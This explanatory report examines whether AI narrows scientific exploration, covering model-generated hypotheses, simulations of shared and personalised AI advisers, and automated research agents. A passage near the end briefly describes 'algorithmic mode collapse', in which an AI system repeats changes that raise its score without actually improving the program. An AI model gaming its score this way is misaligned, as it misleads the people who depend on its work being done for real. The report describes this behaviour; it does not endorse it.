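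Models that answer without first reasoning through the problem produced the most similar hypotheses. Reasoning models' hypotheses varied more, but the researchers could not establish whether they varied more or less than people's. Hypotheses from the same company's models were no more alike than those from different companies' models, unlike in the study of language models' shared errors described earlier.

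Every model was less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, for example that a drug has no effect on memory. Scientists need such hypotheses to learn which ideas to abandon. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to the shortage of published null results in the training data.

Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. An increase in an idea's rated probability of being true raised their willingness to adopt it about 2.6 times as much as an equal increase in its novelty. A model that produced more varied ideas might therefore have little effect if scientists kept choosing the familiar ones.

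Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that reported a null result had been rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and then fell in both fields. The timing fits their explanation, but other things changed after 2022, including the amount of research on COVID-19.

### When everyone asks the same AI

Researchers can use simulations to study how AI affects scientific discovery, since nobody can rerun science without AI. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates communities of 100 researchers. Each researcher makes 20 yes-or-no choices about beliefs, tools and methods, which gives about a million possible combinations. The value of each choice depends on five others, so a change that helps one researcher may hurt another.

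Researchers normally change one choice at a time or copy a more successful colleague, so they can get stuck with a combination of choices that no single change would improve, even though a much better combination exists. A community is less likely to get stuck if its members start with different combinations and do not copy each other too soon.

O'Brien and colleagues then added an AI that gives advice on four of the 20 choices. A shared AI passes on the choices of a researcher who is currently doing well. A personalised AI tries all 16 combinations of the four choices and recommends the best one for the researcher who asked. Researchers sometimes ask the AI instead of copying a colleague in one version of the simulation, and instead of experimenting themselves in the other.

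The table shows which community did best in the long run. In the mixed community, only half of the researchers have the personalised AI.

| | Ask the AI 25% of the time | Ask the AI 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Instead of copying a colleague | Personalised AI | Mixed |
| Instead of experimenting | Personalised AI, slightly ahead of mixed | Mixed |

Researchers who shared an AI quickly began making similar choices, and their community settled on a poor solution. When the AI replaced experiments, this community always did worst. Giving each researcher a different answer prevented the rapid loss of diversity, but only if researchers did not ask too often. When they asked the personalised AI instead of experimenting 75% of the time, they did worse than researchers with no AI.

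Part of that harm came from wasted turns and had little to do with sameness. Once the AI had found the best four choices for a researcher, it had nothing to add, but each further request still used up a turn. A real scientist who gets a useless answer from a chatbot can run an experiment the same afternoon, so the simulation probably exaggerates the harm of asking often. The mixed community avoided the problem because the researchers without AI kept experimenting, and the others could copy those researchers' findings.

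The results also depend on the kind of problem. Frequent use of the personalised AI helped when each choice depended on ten others instead of five. Small changes are a poor guide to such problems, so the AI's ability to change four things at once stayed useful for longer.

### Cheaper experiments and crowded fields

AI could also widen the search by making unlikely ideas affordable to test. If an idea has a 5% chance of producing a result worth $1 million, its expected return is $50,000, so testing it is a good investment at $20,000 but a poor one at $100,000. Bao and colleagues suggest that biologists and medical scientists are especially cautious because failed experiments are expensive in their fields. Cheaper tests might make them bolder, but they could also spend the savings on more tests of safe ideas.

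Protein research is one example of AI widening the range of things scientists can study. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that the AI model ESMFold made it possible to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins known from genetic material in the environment, and that AI can design working proteins very different from known natural ones. In both cases, however, people had chosen the problem.

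Scientists crowded into the same topics long before they had AI tools. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth (2026) blames a system that judges scientists by their papers, citations and grants, which makes safe projects the sensible choice. He cites a 2015 survey in which 69% of members of a large American scientific association said that projects expected to yield quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. These incentives are a reason not to blame AI for all the crowding in science today, and to doubt that cheaper experiments will do much to relieve it, since a scientist who needs another grant next year still has to produce results.

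### Systems that choose what to try

There is much less evidence about AI systems that direct their own research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems worked on ten known problems with the behaviour of AI models and chose their own methods. On most problems, they began with a variety of methods and settled on one type part-way through, but on three they kept exploring to the end.

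Settling on one method is sensible if it is the best available. On average, the systems gained only about a fifth of their final score in the later phase, when they had largely converged. That could mean they had already found most of the possible improvements, or that they stopped looking too soon. Only trying the neglected methods would show which. Because people chose the ten problems, the experiment also does not show whether AI systems would ask a narrower range of questions than scientists do.

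A system can also settle on a method for a bad reason. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes "algorithmic mode collapse", in which an AI system trying to improve a program keeps making the same few kinds of change because they reliably raise its score, even though they may not improve the program.

Developers can instruct systems to diversify. The Station is a shared environment for AI research agents described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). Its prompts include instructions to assess whether an agent's work differs from the others' or merely follows a trend, to identify up to three technical assumptions that everyone is relying on, and to suggest how the agent could challenge them. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) proposes having models draw analogies to find a wider range of solutions.

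Such instructions could fail if every agent identifies the same assumption and abandons it in the same way. Checking each idea separately would not reveal this because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the existing literature and still follow a handful of templates. Developers would need to compare the ideas with one another, then test enough of the unusual ones to find out whether the extra variety leads to better discoveries.
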